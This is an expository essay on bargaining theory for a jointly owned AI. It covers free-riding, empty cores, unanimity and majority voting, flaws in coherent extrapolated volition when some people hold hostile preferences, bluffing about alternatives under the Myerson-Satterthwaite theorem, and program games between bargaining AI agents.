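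*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) shows that free-riding may remain a problem even when owners can exclude outsiders. It may therefore threaten a joint AI, although the owners' ability to refuse outsiders access can make the threat seem smaller than it is for safety research. Suppose two families on an island want an electricity cable. Each values a high-quality cable, which costs 32, at 24 and a low-quality cable, which costs 25, at 20. If they buy the better cable together and split the cost equally, each gains 24 − 16 = 8.

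Suppose instead that one family refuses to pay for any cable. The other knows that it can sell access later, for half of what access is worth to its neighbour. Counting the value of its own use, minus the cable's cost, plus the sale, it would gain 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the better cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the cheaper one, so it buys the cheaper one. The family that refused then pays 10 for access worth 20, so it gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by sharing the cost of the better cable. A company could similarly refuse to help pay for a joint AI because it expects to buy access once the AI exists. The owners might then build a worse system than they and the company would have chosen together.

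This works only if the family can commit to ignoring every offer until the cable is in place. Paltseva and Ellingsen describe a later model in *Confining the Coase Theorem*. When there are only two parties, every equilibrium they consider is efficient, but with more than two parties and voluntary participation, there are situations where none of those equilibria is efficient.

### When two of the three would rather leave

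A deal is individually rational if each party gets at least as much as it could get by itself. With three or more parties, some of them may also be able to leave together. The core is the set of deals that no individual party or group of parties could beat by leaving.

Suppose A, B and C would each get 10 alone, any two of them would get 70 together, and all three would get 90. An equal split among the three gives each of them 30, three times what it would get alone. But A and B get only 60 in total under this deal, so they could leave and split 70 instead, taking 35 each.

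No other division of the 90 would keep every pair in the deal. Each pair (A and B, A and C, B and C) needs at least 70, so the three pairs' totals would have to add up to at least 210. But each party belongs to two pairs, so the totals always add up to 2 × 90 = 180. At least one pair must therefore get 60 or less, which is below the 70 it needs, so the core is empty.

The parties could go on making better offers forever. If A and B make a deal that gives them 35 each, C is left with 10. C can then offer B 45 and keep 25, which makes both better off. That leaves A with 10, so A offers C 35 and keeps 35. B is now left out and has reason to make the next offer.

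If each pair could get only 55 by leaving the deal, the equal split would be stable, because it gives each pair 60. It would remain stable for any pair value up to 60. Some unequal splits are stable too. With pairs worth 55, no party can get more than 35, or the other two would have less than 55 and would leave. A deal that gives A and B 35 each and C 20 is just inside the core.

Ellingsen and Paltseva argue that an empty core does not prove that the Coase theorem fails, although some economists have claimed it does, because failing to predict any outcome is different from predicting an inefficient one. They cite a similar reply by Coase himself. Before any pair can leave, the three parties might all sign a contract that forbids separate deals. Or A and B might sign first, for 35 each, and then let C in. Admitting C raises the total from 80 to 90, and an equal split of the extra 10 would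 give A and B 38.3 each and C 13.3. The parties then get the full 90, but C gets far less than the 30 it would get from an equal split of the total, because it was too late to join a pair.

### What happens to those left behind

The value two parties get by leaving a three-way deal depends on what the third does next. If C would stay idle, A and B may get 70 and will want to leave. If C would start a race that cut the value of A and B's joint AI to 55, they would do better to stay in the equal split. C's ability to do harm, which lets it block a deal between A and B, can therefore also help hold a deal among all three together.

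One cautious assumption is that a group that leaves a deal can count only on what it could get if everyone else tried to hurt it as much as possible. Few groups would then leave, and many deals would look stable, but some would look stable only because of threats that nobody would carry out. *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) instead assumes that each group, when it forms, rationally predicts how everyone else will divide into groups. In this model, all the parties cooperate only in some cases, even though they have complete information and can write binding agreements.

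In the safety example, whether one of the four developers gains by leaving depends on what the other three are predicted to do. A developer that leaves gets 22 if the others continue their safety work, but only 10 if they stop. Since the three would still gain by continuing, it is sensible to predict that they will, so a developer gains by leaving. If safety work were worth 0.3 per unit to each developer instead of 0.4, three developers would together get back only 0.9 for each unit and would stop, while all four would get back 1.2 and would continue. Any one developer could then block the deal by leaving, and none would gain by doing so because the others would stop.

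### Unanimity and majority rule in an experiment

The voting rule affects both whether parties reach a deal and which of them gain from it. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, had 240 students in Bilbao play bargaining games in groups of three. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposed a division of 100 tokens, and all three voted on it. If the proposal failed, there was a one-third chance that the talks would end and each player would get a fixed fallback payoff. Otherwise, they played another round. Half of the sessions required all three votes to pass a proposal, and the others required two.

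Without a deal, the three players would get either 20 tokens each, or 0, 20 and 40, or 0, 0 and 60. These amounts always totaled 60, which was 40 less than a deal was worth. In theory, every first proposal should have passed. When the players would get equal amounts without a deal, 77% of first proposals passed under majority rule and 46% under unanimity. If later rounds had gone like the first, groups would have reached a deal 91% of the time under majority rule and 72% under unanimity.

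| Alternatives | Votes needed | First proposals that passed | Average payoffs, in the same order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | All three | 30% | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 | 83.7 |
| 0, 20, 40 | Two | 78% | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 | 95.3 |
| 0, 0, 60 | All three | 38% | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 | 83.4 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Two | 79% | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 | 94.7 |

Under unanimity, groups lost about 11 tokens on average, more than a quarter of the possible gain. But unanimity protected the player who would get the most if talks failed. A player who would get 60 tokens without a deal averaged 58.7 under unanimity and 28.5, less than half its no-deal amount, under majority rule. Under majority rule, the other two players could make a deal without this player, and often did, because winning its vote would have taken the most tokens.

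The theory predicts that under majority rule, a player with an alternative of 60 will vote for any offer above 37, because if the proposal failed, the player would probably be left out of the next deal. For the same reason, a majority can in theory pass a deal that leaves everyone, including those who voted for it, worse off than no deal. Under unanimity, the theory rules out such deals because any player can hold out for its alternative.

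Some refusals under unanimity protected no one. When each player's alternative was 20, a proposal of 40 for the proposer and 30 for each of the others passed only 38% of the time, while an almost exactly equal split passed 85% of the time. Players with low alternatives lost on average by being the only one to reject a proposal, so some were apparently willing to accept a loss to avoid an unequal deal. Others had good reason to refuse, since players with an alternative of 60 were offered only 51 on average. Parties to a joint AI may also offer someone less than their alternative if they consider equal shares fair and one of them has a much better alternative than the rest.

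### The case for a veto

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament should vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass it only if nearly everyone agreed. If a project is worth more than it costs, there must be a way to share the cost that leaves everyone better off. If nobody can find one, the project may not be worth having, and a bare majority that approved it would be making the others pay for its own benefit.

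James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They distinguished two burdens of group decisions. The first is the harm people suffer when others decide against their interests, which falls as the required majority grows and disappears under unanimity. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which grows with the number of people who must consent, partly because each can hold out for better terms. A group should choose the rule that minimizes the total burden, and for many decisions that rule will require less than unanimity.

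A unanimity rule is most valuable to parties that can no longer leave. Before A, B and C build a joint AI, each can protect itself by staying out. Once they have handed over their chips and staff, two of them could vote to make the AI serve only themselves, taking 45 each and leaving the third with nothing. A party that foresees this may refuse to join, even if the original terms would give it 30 instead of 10. Giving each party a veto over changes to the compromise objective would remove that danger, and so can make the first agreement possible.

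A party can also use the same veto to exploit the others. If the joint AI needs a change that would benefit everyone, such as a repair to a dangerous fault, one party could refuse until the others paid it most of what the repair was worth to them. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to agree unanimously on which decisions would need only a smaller majority. Before people know which side of later votes they will be on, they may all gain from a rule under which each will sometimes lose. Parties that already know they will usually be in the minority have less reason to agree to such a rule, and they need the veto most.

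## Can a few people with hostile preferences rule out every compromise?

Some proposals for a joint AI make every living person a party, with a say in its objective. Among about eight billion people, some will want others to suffer, and they may count an AI that helps everyone as a loss.

### An AI meant to give nobody a reason to fight

The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that an AI far more capable than any human should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where these extrapolated wishes strongly agree. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example. Nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, but people would disagree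 about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene in the choice of toppings.

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give nobody alive today a motive to fight over the AI's initial design. Suppose a man called Dennis thinks he should own the world. Nobody else would advise the programmers to obey him, and if advisers may not mention their own names, they have to recommend a general policy. Yudkowsky also imagined al-Qaeda programmers asking what they would advise an atheistic American Jew who was building the same AI. They couldn't persuade such a person to include only Muslims, so they would recommend including everyone. Arbital adds that people can agree on this more easily before the AI has worked out any answers, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to let an experiment decide.

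This argument persuades only people who are looking for a principle that others could accept. Yudkowsky set aside projects run by people like Dennis, and didn't know whether the remaining projects would still have something to fight over. Hibbard objected in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that the proposal leaves out the politics that come before the AI exists. Governments and large companies had far more money than Yudkowsky's institute, and Hibbard expected the US government to take over any small project that came close to succeeding. If the AI found too little agreement to act on, nothing in the proposal would stop someone else from building an AI with other goals.

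A reader's comment on the Arbital entry turns this into an objection about individual rationality. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The reader argued that the natural way to prevent conflict would be to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weights may be enough for people who mainly want happy, ordinary lives, because the AI could make everyone rich. They are less likely to satisfy people who also care about how the rest of the world turns out.

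### Bargaining as if a lottery would decide

Arbital's version of CEV settles disagreements with a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 for someone unsure which moral theory is right. In Bostrom's model, delegates for the various theories bargain over what to do. In parliamentary CEV, the delegates represent people instead. They bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with an option that has 10% of the votes having a 10% chance of winning, although the lottery never takes place. If the talks failed, each delegate would vote for its own favourite, so the disagreement point is a random dictatorship.

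The imaginary lottery protects minorities from majorities. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) describes a case in which 51% of people agree about everything and would slightly like to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Under majority rule, the AI would hurt the minority. If the majority believed it had a 49% chance of losing the lottery, it would immediately give up this wish in exchange for a compromise. Arbital expected the model to protect animals too, since a minority that cared strongly about them could use its influence on that one issue.

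However, Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that the lottery gives the most leverage to whoever wants to do the most harm. If a few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise, their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the others offer them something better. The other delegates have to treat those few votes as a real chance that the punishment will happen, so they will concede a great deal to change them. Rules that disregard bluffs don't help, because the fanatics sincerely want the punishment and aren't just threatening it strategically.

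Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on the Arbital page. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If a future that does nothing for the other 99% is worth 0 to them, heaven is worth 1 and hell −100. The lottery is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

to each of them. They would do better to surrender the whole future to the 1%, for any purpose that didn't hurt them, because that is worth 0.

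Surrendering everything is the worst deal the 99% would accept, but they might get a better one. Suppose the fanatics value controlling the whole future for harmless purposes as much as they value hell, and value any smaller share in proportion to its size. The fanatics' share under Nash's solution then depends on whether the two groups bargain as blocs or each person counts separately in the Nash product.

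| How bad hell is, compared with how good heaven is | Worth of the lottery to the 99% | Fanatics' share, bargaining as two blocs | Fanatics' share, each person counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bad, only worthless | 0.99 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 times | −0.01 | 51% | 2% |
| 1,000 times | −9.01 | 100% | 11% |
| 9,900 times | −98.01 | 100% | 100% |

Counting people separately protects the 99% fairly well in Yudkowsky's example, but that protection disappears as hell gets worse. The smaller the group of fanatics, the worse hell must be to make the lottery worth less than nothing to everyone else. With one fanatic in a million, hell would have to be about a million times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg's claim that a tiny group could dominate the AI therefore depends on there being almost no limit to how bad things could get for a person.

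Cederborg's fanatics want punishment rather than resources, and they prefer a guaranteed lesser punishment to a small chance of the worst one. If 1% of people wanted a hell a million times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would be worth about −9,999 to everyone else, on a scale where heaven is worth 1. The others would then accept guaranteed torment almost 100 times as bad as the hell in Yudkowsky's example. Compared with the lottery, that deal would be individually rational for everyone.

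According to *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (Cederborg and Chi, 2024), this flaw went unnoticed for many years. It does little harm in the setting Bostrom had in mind, because the moral theories that one person finds plausible rarely call for harm to other theories. But among billions of people, some will certainly want to hurt others. Yudkowsky now considers the flaw more than enough reason not to start from a random dictatorship.

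Returning to a weighted sum wouldn't necessarily help. Cederborg considers an AI that rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance across the available options, then adds them up. Someone who wants only one option, and finds all the others equally worthless, has almost no variance before rescaling. With N options, rescaling makes that person's favourite worth √N more than any other option. For someone who likes half of the options and dislikes the rest, the difference between a liked option and a disliked one is only 2. Eight billion such people could together lose at most 16 billion, so the person who wants only one option would outweigh them all if there were more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. An AI that could rearrange the world in detail would have far more options than that.

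### Only improvements on a world without superintelligence

A safer rule might forbid the AI to make anyone worse off. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, the researcher davidad (2023) argued that plans for powerful AI should come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. One practical reason was that engineers and governments need to be able to work together without hiding their goals. The post proposed Nash's solution with a random dictatorship as the disagreement point, and Cederborg replied that this had the same flaw as parliamentary CEV.

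davidad replied that the random dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence. A fanatic who won the draw couldn't choose hell, because it would leave the heretics worse off than if nobody had built the AI. The 99% in Yudkowsky's example would therefore not need to make concessions to the fanatics to avoid hell.

Cederborg agreed that this was an important difference but argued that the rule would forbid everything. In Cederborg's example, Gregg and Jeff each believe that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. They disagree about who the heretics are, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. The argument needs these premises:

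- The AI may act only if nobody ends up worse off than in a world without superintelligence.
- People judge this by everything they care about, including what happens to others.
- Gregg and Jeff would each rather have no superintelligence than one that spares people he considers heretics.
- Nothing else the AI could offer would change either man's mind.
- Anyone the AI punished would be worse off than without it.

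If the AI spares any person, Gregg or Jeff vetoes it, and if it punishes that person, the victim vetoes it. Gregg and Jeff can produce this deadlock by themselves. Gregg doesn't consider himself a heretic, so Jeff must be the one who does. Gregg won't accept his own punishment, and Jeff won't accept an AI that spares Gregg. One fanatic and one unwilling heretic would also be enough. No option is then an improvement for everyone, so the bargaining never begins.

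People without hostile preferences can also rule out every compromise. Suppose one person would find any superintelligence intolerable unless it rebuilt a certain ruined temple, and another would find it intolerable if it did. Neither wants to hurt anyone, but no superintelligence would be tolerable to both. Hostile preferences easily create such conflicts because each fanatic's demand is about other people, who have strong reasons to refuse it.

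### Could anything win Gregg's consent?

The strongest premise is that nothing could change Gregg's mind. People who believe that their neighbours deserve hell still trade with them and live under the same laws, so most of them evidently accept some benefits that heretics share. If Gregg lost 20 units of utility because an AI spared heretics but gained 30 because it cured his children's diseases, he would be 10 units better off and would agree.

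One could defend the premise by saying that Gregg's loss is infinite, but that would make him a very unusual person. He would have to reject any AI with even a one-in-a-billion chance of sparing a heretic, whatever else it offered. Even in a world without superintelligence, somebody might build such an AI later, and Gregg would have to give up everything else he cared about to make that slightly less likely. Nash's utilities can't represent such preferences because they are always finite.

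But the premise can hold even with a finite loss, as long as the benefits have a limit. If nothing the AI could do for Gregg were worth more than 50 to him, and he counted sparing heretics as a loss of 60, he would refuse every offer. Some people have died rather than renounce their faith, so someone might plausibly turn down a long and comfortable life on a point of religious duty.

Whether such a person exists depends on how rare these preferences are. If one person in a billion were like Gregg, a population of eight billion would contain about eight of them, and the chance of none would be about 0.03%. If the rate were one in 100 billion, the chance of none would be 92%. Nobody has measured preferences this rare, and what people say about hell is poor evidence of what they would refuse. Still, a rule that can fail because of one person in eight billion is a fragile basis for a deal.

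Compensation can break a deadlock under the improvements-only rule, but it rewards the most hostile people who are still willing to settle. If the most the AI could offer Gregg were worth 70 to him instead of 50, he would agree, but only in return for at least 60. A neighbour with no objection to heretics would agree for almost nothing. Cederborg warns that if a deal is possible at all, people like Gregg will have much more power over the far future because of what they want to do to others.

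Gregg's veto also depends on the choice of baseline. He owns no chip factory and probably couldn't stop a group of states from building an AI. He can block the deal only because the rule compares it with a world without superintelligence, whether or not that world is a real possibility. Suppose that without a deal there would be a 60% chance that someone else built an AI that spared heretics and a 40% chance of a catastrophe. If the deal's AI were no worse for Gregg than that one, and he thought a catastrophe was worse than either, he would gain from the deal, so it would be individually rational even for him. However, comparing the deal with what would really happen without it gives up the protection that davidad's rule was meant to provide.

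### Deciding which preferences count

There are several ways to go ahead despite people like Gregg and Jeff. Each may leave someone worse off by their own standards, so justifying it requires a moral judgement about whose wishes count, not just individual rationality.

Cederborg would let people control which preferences about them the AI takes into account. If someone has a preference about Steve, the AI would ignore it unless it showed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The fanatics' delegates could then no longer vote for hell. In Yudkowsky's example, the lottery would be worth at least 0.99 to everyone else, because the 1% could at worst use the future for something worthless to the others.

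This filter works well on a plain wish to hurt Steve, but other wishes are harder to classify. Gregg might sincerely believe that punishment would save Steve's soul, and so describe his wish as concern for Steve's well-being. He might also say that he objects to the AI neglecting its duty, not to anything about Steve. The filter would have to recognise both as wishes for Steve to suffer. It could also block wishes that most people would respect. If Steve had attacked someone, the victim might want the AI to keep him locked up, and Steve wouldn't approve. The AI could still consider the victim's wish to be safe, but somebody has to decide how to separate that from a wish to punish. Cederborg admits that the idea is very underspecified, and regards it as necessary for a safe AI but far from sufficient. The filter also doesn't help with the ruined temple, since neither of those preferences is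 about a person.

Personal boundaries offer another way to stop people from bargaining over harm. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that bargainers need a protected place, such as their homes, to return to if the talks fail. Critch suggests looking for existing boundaries, such as skin, fences and national borders, and asking whether physical strength or social convention protects them. If neither does, one can ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew their own positions. The disagreement point would then be that everyone goes home and is left alone.

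With that disagreement point, nobody has to make concessions to avoid hell. But Cederborg objects that Gregg and Jeff would never have agreed to respect the boundaries of heretics. Whether they would agree depends on what the veil hides. If it hides only their wealth and strength, they would still demand punishment. If it also hides their religion, as Rawls's version would, each has good reason to agree because he might turn out to be the heretic. But then the people who agree no longer have the convictions that made Gregg and Jeff refuse. Boundaries may also give weak protection against a powerful AI that wants to hurt someone, because, as Cederborg notes, it could attack whatever Steve cares about, which might be far from his body and home.

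A more drastic solution is to leave some people out. Arbital describes a fallback in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish, for instance by wanting to own artificial people as slaves. The AI would first work out everyone's extrapolated wishes, then check whether the project's contributors would approve the result, according to their own extrapolated wishes. If they would not, the AI would start again without the parts of anyone's extrapolated mind that would use unchecked power with no concern for others. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI would shut down. Arbital defends the exclusion as poetic justice, because people who would disregard others can hardly complain about being disregarded themselves.

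The contributors gain a veto that nobody else has. The people left out also have a reason to fight the project, and CEV was supposed to avoid giving people such reasons. Exclusion can also be dangerous for them. In another of Cederborg's examples, the AI only has to satisfy Bob, who wants half of humanity punished as heretics, and Dave, who wants people to have good lives on average. Suppose the AI makes life better by 10 for everyone Bob approves of and worse by 4 for every heretic. Average well-being rises by 3, so Dave agrees, and Bob gets the punishment he wants. The heretics are worse off, but their agreement isn't required.

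Arbital's entry makes a similar choice at the outset about who counts. It leaves out animals and the dead, partly because they can't withdraw their support from the project. It includes infants and isolated tribes, who can't withdraw support either, partly because ignoring powerless living people would seem unkind.

Perhaps better-informed people wouldn't be hostile at all. Yudkowsky describes a man called Fred who has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI shouldn't count it among his wishes. More knowledge could also change the minds of people whose hostility rests on false beliefs about religion or their neighbours.

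This works for Fred because he already wants to be rid of his hatred. Gregg may be proud of his convictions, and more time to think may only make them more consistent. Reflection would also have to change everyone like him, since one remaining holdout could keep the set of improvements empty. The designers could adjust the extrapolation method until even Gregg gave in, but then they would be choosing his values for him. Even if his improved self would approve of the AI, the real Gregg will decide whether to support or fight it based on his current beliefs.

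## What happens when parties can misstate their alternatives?

So far, we have assumed that A and B each know what a race is worth to the other. In practice, each developer's alternative depends partly on unreleased systems and private plans, so the other has to take its word for much of it. The two may honestly disagree about who would win a race, but either may also misstate what it believes.

Critch points out that a party may exaggerate its BATNA so that the other will "sweeten the deal" by giving it more weight in the joint AI's objective. It may also exaggerate how much the AI's decisions matter to it. If the true alternatives are worth 36 to A and 24 to B, Nash's solution gives A 51. If A convinces B that racing is worth 46 to A, A gets 56 and B gets 34. B accepts because 34 is still 10 more than it would get from racing.

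If B also adds 10 to its alternative, the bluffs cancel out and the split returns to 51 and 39. But if each adds 16, they claim to need 52 and 40. That totals 92, but the joint AI offers only 90, so there seems to be no acceptable deal, and they race for 36 and 24. Either could admit to bluffing, but the first to do so would reveal that it would settle for less.

Even a cautious negotiator has a reason to bluff a little. If A overstates the value of its alternative by 1 unit and the deal still goes ahead, A gets half a unit more. If B is honest, the bluff can only prevent a deal whose total gain was less than 1 unit, so A loses less than half a unit. Larger bluffs gain A more if the deal goes ahead, but they can also prevent more valuable deals.

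### Why better rules can't always help

Perhaps a cleverer bargaining procedure could make honesty pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in some situations no procedure can do this without losing worthwhile deals. They studied a seller with one indivisible object and a possible buyer, under these conditions:

- Each knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other, and the two valuations are independent.
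- Each valuation could lie anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both care only about their expected gain, measured in money.
- Either can refuse to take part if, knowing its own valuation, it expects to lose.
- Nobody else adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The theorem covers every set of rules, including long exchanges of offers. For any set of rules, a mediator could ask both sides for their valuations in confidence, then carry out whatever they would have done under those rules. Anyone who gained by lying to the mediator would also have gained by behaving differently under the original rules. So it is enough to study procedures in which both sides report honestly.

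In the standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases without a sale as zero. A mediator could achieve this by charging the buyer the seller's cost and paying the seller the buyer's value, so that neither could improve its own price by lying. But if the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.7, the mediator collects 0.4 and pays out 0.7, losing 0.3. On average it loses 1/6, the entire gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no fully efficient procedure can work with a smaller subsidy.

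They show that without a subsidy, the gap between value and cost must average at least 1/2 among completed sales. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the gap would average only 1/3, so some of the less valuable sales have to fail. If a sale requires a gap of at least g, the average gap is (1 + 2g)/3, which reaches 1/2 when g is 1/4. The best procedure therefore completes a sale only when the gap is at least 1/4. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but because these have the least to gain, the expected gain is still 9/64, or 84% of the 1/6 that full efficiency would yield.

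A simple game achieves this result. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average of the two if the buyer's is higher. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 1/4 plus two-thirds of its cost, and the buyer offers 1/12 plus two-thirds of its value. If the seller's cost is 0.4 and the buyer's value is 0.6, the seller asks for 0.517 and the buyer offers 0.483, so they don't trade, though trading would have given them a combined gain of 0.2.

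### Two developers with secret alternatives

A developer that joins a shared project gives up its chance in a race, much as a seller gives up an object. B can offer A at most 90 minus B's alternative. If each alternative is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 90, the standard example applies with every number multiplied by 90. Sharing whenever it was worthwhile would produce an average gain of 15, but the best workable procedure produces only 12.7. Under that procedure, the developers share only if they would gain at least 22.5 in total.

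In the game of naming prices, each developer claims to need 22.5 plus two-thirds of its true alternative. With alternatives of 36 and 24, A claims 46.5 and B claims 38.5. They split the remaining 5 of the 90 evenly, so A gets 49 and B gets 41. If A's alternative is 48 instead, A claims 54.5. The claims then total 93, which is more than the 90 available, so the developers race even though sharing would have gained them 18 together.

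Real developers don't fit the theorem exactly because their alternatives aren't independent. Whatever makes A more likely to win makes B less likely to win. B might also take A's willingness to sign as evidence that A is weak, and hold out for more. The textbook section *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* notes that the result holds for any distribution of valuations, but correlated information can change it. For example, a mediator might check one developer's claims against the other's.

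According to the same section, efficient trade may be possible when the parties can trade any quantity instead of a single object. Developers could similarly pool some of their chips and keep the rest. The theorem also assumes that the parties can pay each other. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, notes that money is central to most negotiations over several things at once, such as mergers. In the example with A and B, shares of the joint AI replace money, which works only if both developers value a share about equally.

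The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. Suppose both developers know that a race carries at least a 55% risk of catastrophe. Then racing can't be worth more than 45 to either developer, however strong that developer is, so both would accept an even split and neither would gain by lying about its strength. Better evidence about the danger could therefore help them agree even if they kept everything else secret.

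A fixed price can also work if only a few valuations are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. At a price of 2, the parties trade exactly when trade is worthwhile. But if every valuation in between has even a small chance of occurring, full efficiency is impossible again.

### When everyone has a veto

When every member has to agree, private information does more harm in a larger group. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each party privately knows how much it would gain or lose. If these amounts are independent, under mild conditions the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile project approaches zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows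 the project is worthwhile.

Suppose a safety project costs 40 per party, and each party's gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The simplest plan is to charge everyone 40 and go ahead if they all agree.

| Parties | Chance that the total gain covers the cost | Chance that everyone agrees to pay 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 36% |
| 5 | 78% | 8% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.6% |

The group could instead charge more to those who gain more, but then each party would have a reason to understate its gain, which amounts to overstating its alternative. Suppose the project goes ahead if the claimed gains cover the cost, and a party that would gain 90 claims only 30. If the others are honest, this lie stops the project 50% of the time with two parties, 13% with ten and almost never with a hundred. In a large group, one party's claim so rarely decides the outcome that the party can understate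 its gain to lower its charge at little risk. If everyone does this, the contributions don't cover the cost.

Without the veto, a large group could build the project and charge everyone 40, because the average gain would almost certainly be close to 50. But about 40% of the parties would gain less than they paid, and the veto exists to protect them.

Large numbers have the opposite effect in a market. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* recounts economists' finding that trade becomes almost fully efficient when there are many buyers and sellers. Anyone who asks too much loses the business to someone else. Bluffing would therefore do less harm to a joint AI that any willing developer could join than to one that needed the consent of every party on a list.

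### Changing what happens if the talks fail

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the seller starts out owning the whole object. In 1987 the economists Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer considered partners who own something together and want it to go to whoever values it most. They showed that more equal ownership can make full efficiency possible.

Suppose developers A and B each own half of a data centre. Each names a price for the whole, and the higher bidder buys the other's half at half the average of the two prices. A developer that hopes to sell has a reason to name a high price, but doing so might make it the buyer instead. Both distort their bids in the same way, so the one that values the data centre more still bids higher. If their values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, full efficiency is possible as long as neither owns more than about 79%.

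*A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)* (Segal and Whinston, 2011) gives a more general starting position. Suppose an efficient procedure would put A in charge of the joint AI 60% of the time and B 40%. If the talks fail, a lottery with the same odds decides who controls it. Roughly speaking, a party could reproduce that lottery by giving the procedure random answers, and it does at least as well by answering honestly, so it has no reason to stay out. A fixed 60–40 division can replace the lottery if a share of the AI is never worth more to a party than the same share of the whole AI's value.

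Rival developers, however, start with separate projects and race if talks fail. To use either idea, they would have to put their projects under joint ownership or bind themselves to a lottery, and a developer that already knows it is strong may refuse. Segal and Whinston's *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* shows that efficient bargaining is impossible under a wide range of property rights. One condition behind this result is that some possible party has no efficient deal to make and would, by staying out, leave the others worse off than any other possible party would. A developer whose own project is worth more than any joint AI could offer might be such a party.

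### Proving how strong one is

B could let inspectors examine its systems instead of asking A to believe it. But a party that proves its alternative also shows the other side how little it would accept. Suppose A can make one final offer, and B's alternative is equally likely to be 24 (weak) or 34 (strong). If A offers 34, B accepts either way and A gets 56. If A offers 24, a weak B accepts and A gets 66, but a strong B refuses and A gets 36 from racing, for an average of 51. So A offers 34, and a weak B gets 10 more than it would if A knew its alternative.

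If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak, A does better to offer 24, which a strong B would refuse. A strong B could save the deal by proving its strength, but A would then offer exactly 34, which is no better for B than racing, so all the gain from the deal would go to A.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies this problem in general, for cases where a party that learned the other's situation would leave the other with no more than its alternative. In some equilibria, a party that can disclose evidence is worse off than if it had none to show. One reason is that the other side may treat silence as a sign of weakness. An AI developer's evidence can also be valuable in itself. If B lets A study an unreleased model, A may learn enough to improve its own chances in a race.

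### Agents that can read each other's code

If AI systems bargained for the parties, each might be able to read the other's program before acting. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked how much this would protect the parties when their demands clash. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants demand different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each assistant might still demand its owner's favourite slot if it expects the other to give way.

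DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. Each program lists outcomes it would accept in place of a clash, and the list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they keep their original demands. Since renegotiation happens only after a clash, a program can list acceptable alternatives and still make ambitious demands.

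Under the paper's assumptions, each party does at least as well by listing enough outcomes to guarantee both sides a payoff floor. A party's floor is the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 for each owner in the meeting example. Renegotiation also never leaves a party worse off than its original program would have. But the paper also shows that parties may get no more than the floor.

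For A and B, the value of this guarantee depends on how much they dislike each other's goals. If each values the other's safe AI at 0, A's worst efficient outcome is a joint AI that serves only B, so A's floor is 0, which doesn't help because A can already get 36 by racing. But if each values the other's safe AI at 80, the floor is 72 for both, above the 55.2 and 52.8 they would get from a race.

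The guarantee assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and that both sides take part. Each side must also believe that listing more outcomes won't make the other bargain harder. That belief may be wrong, because a program that detects its opponent will accept the floor might shorten its own list to offer nothing better.

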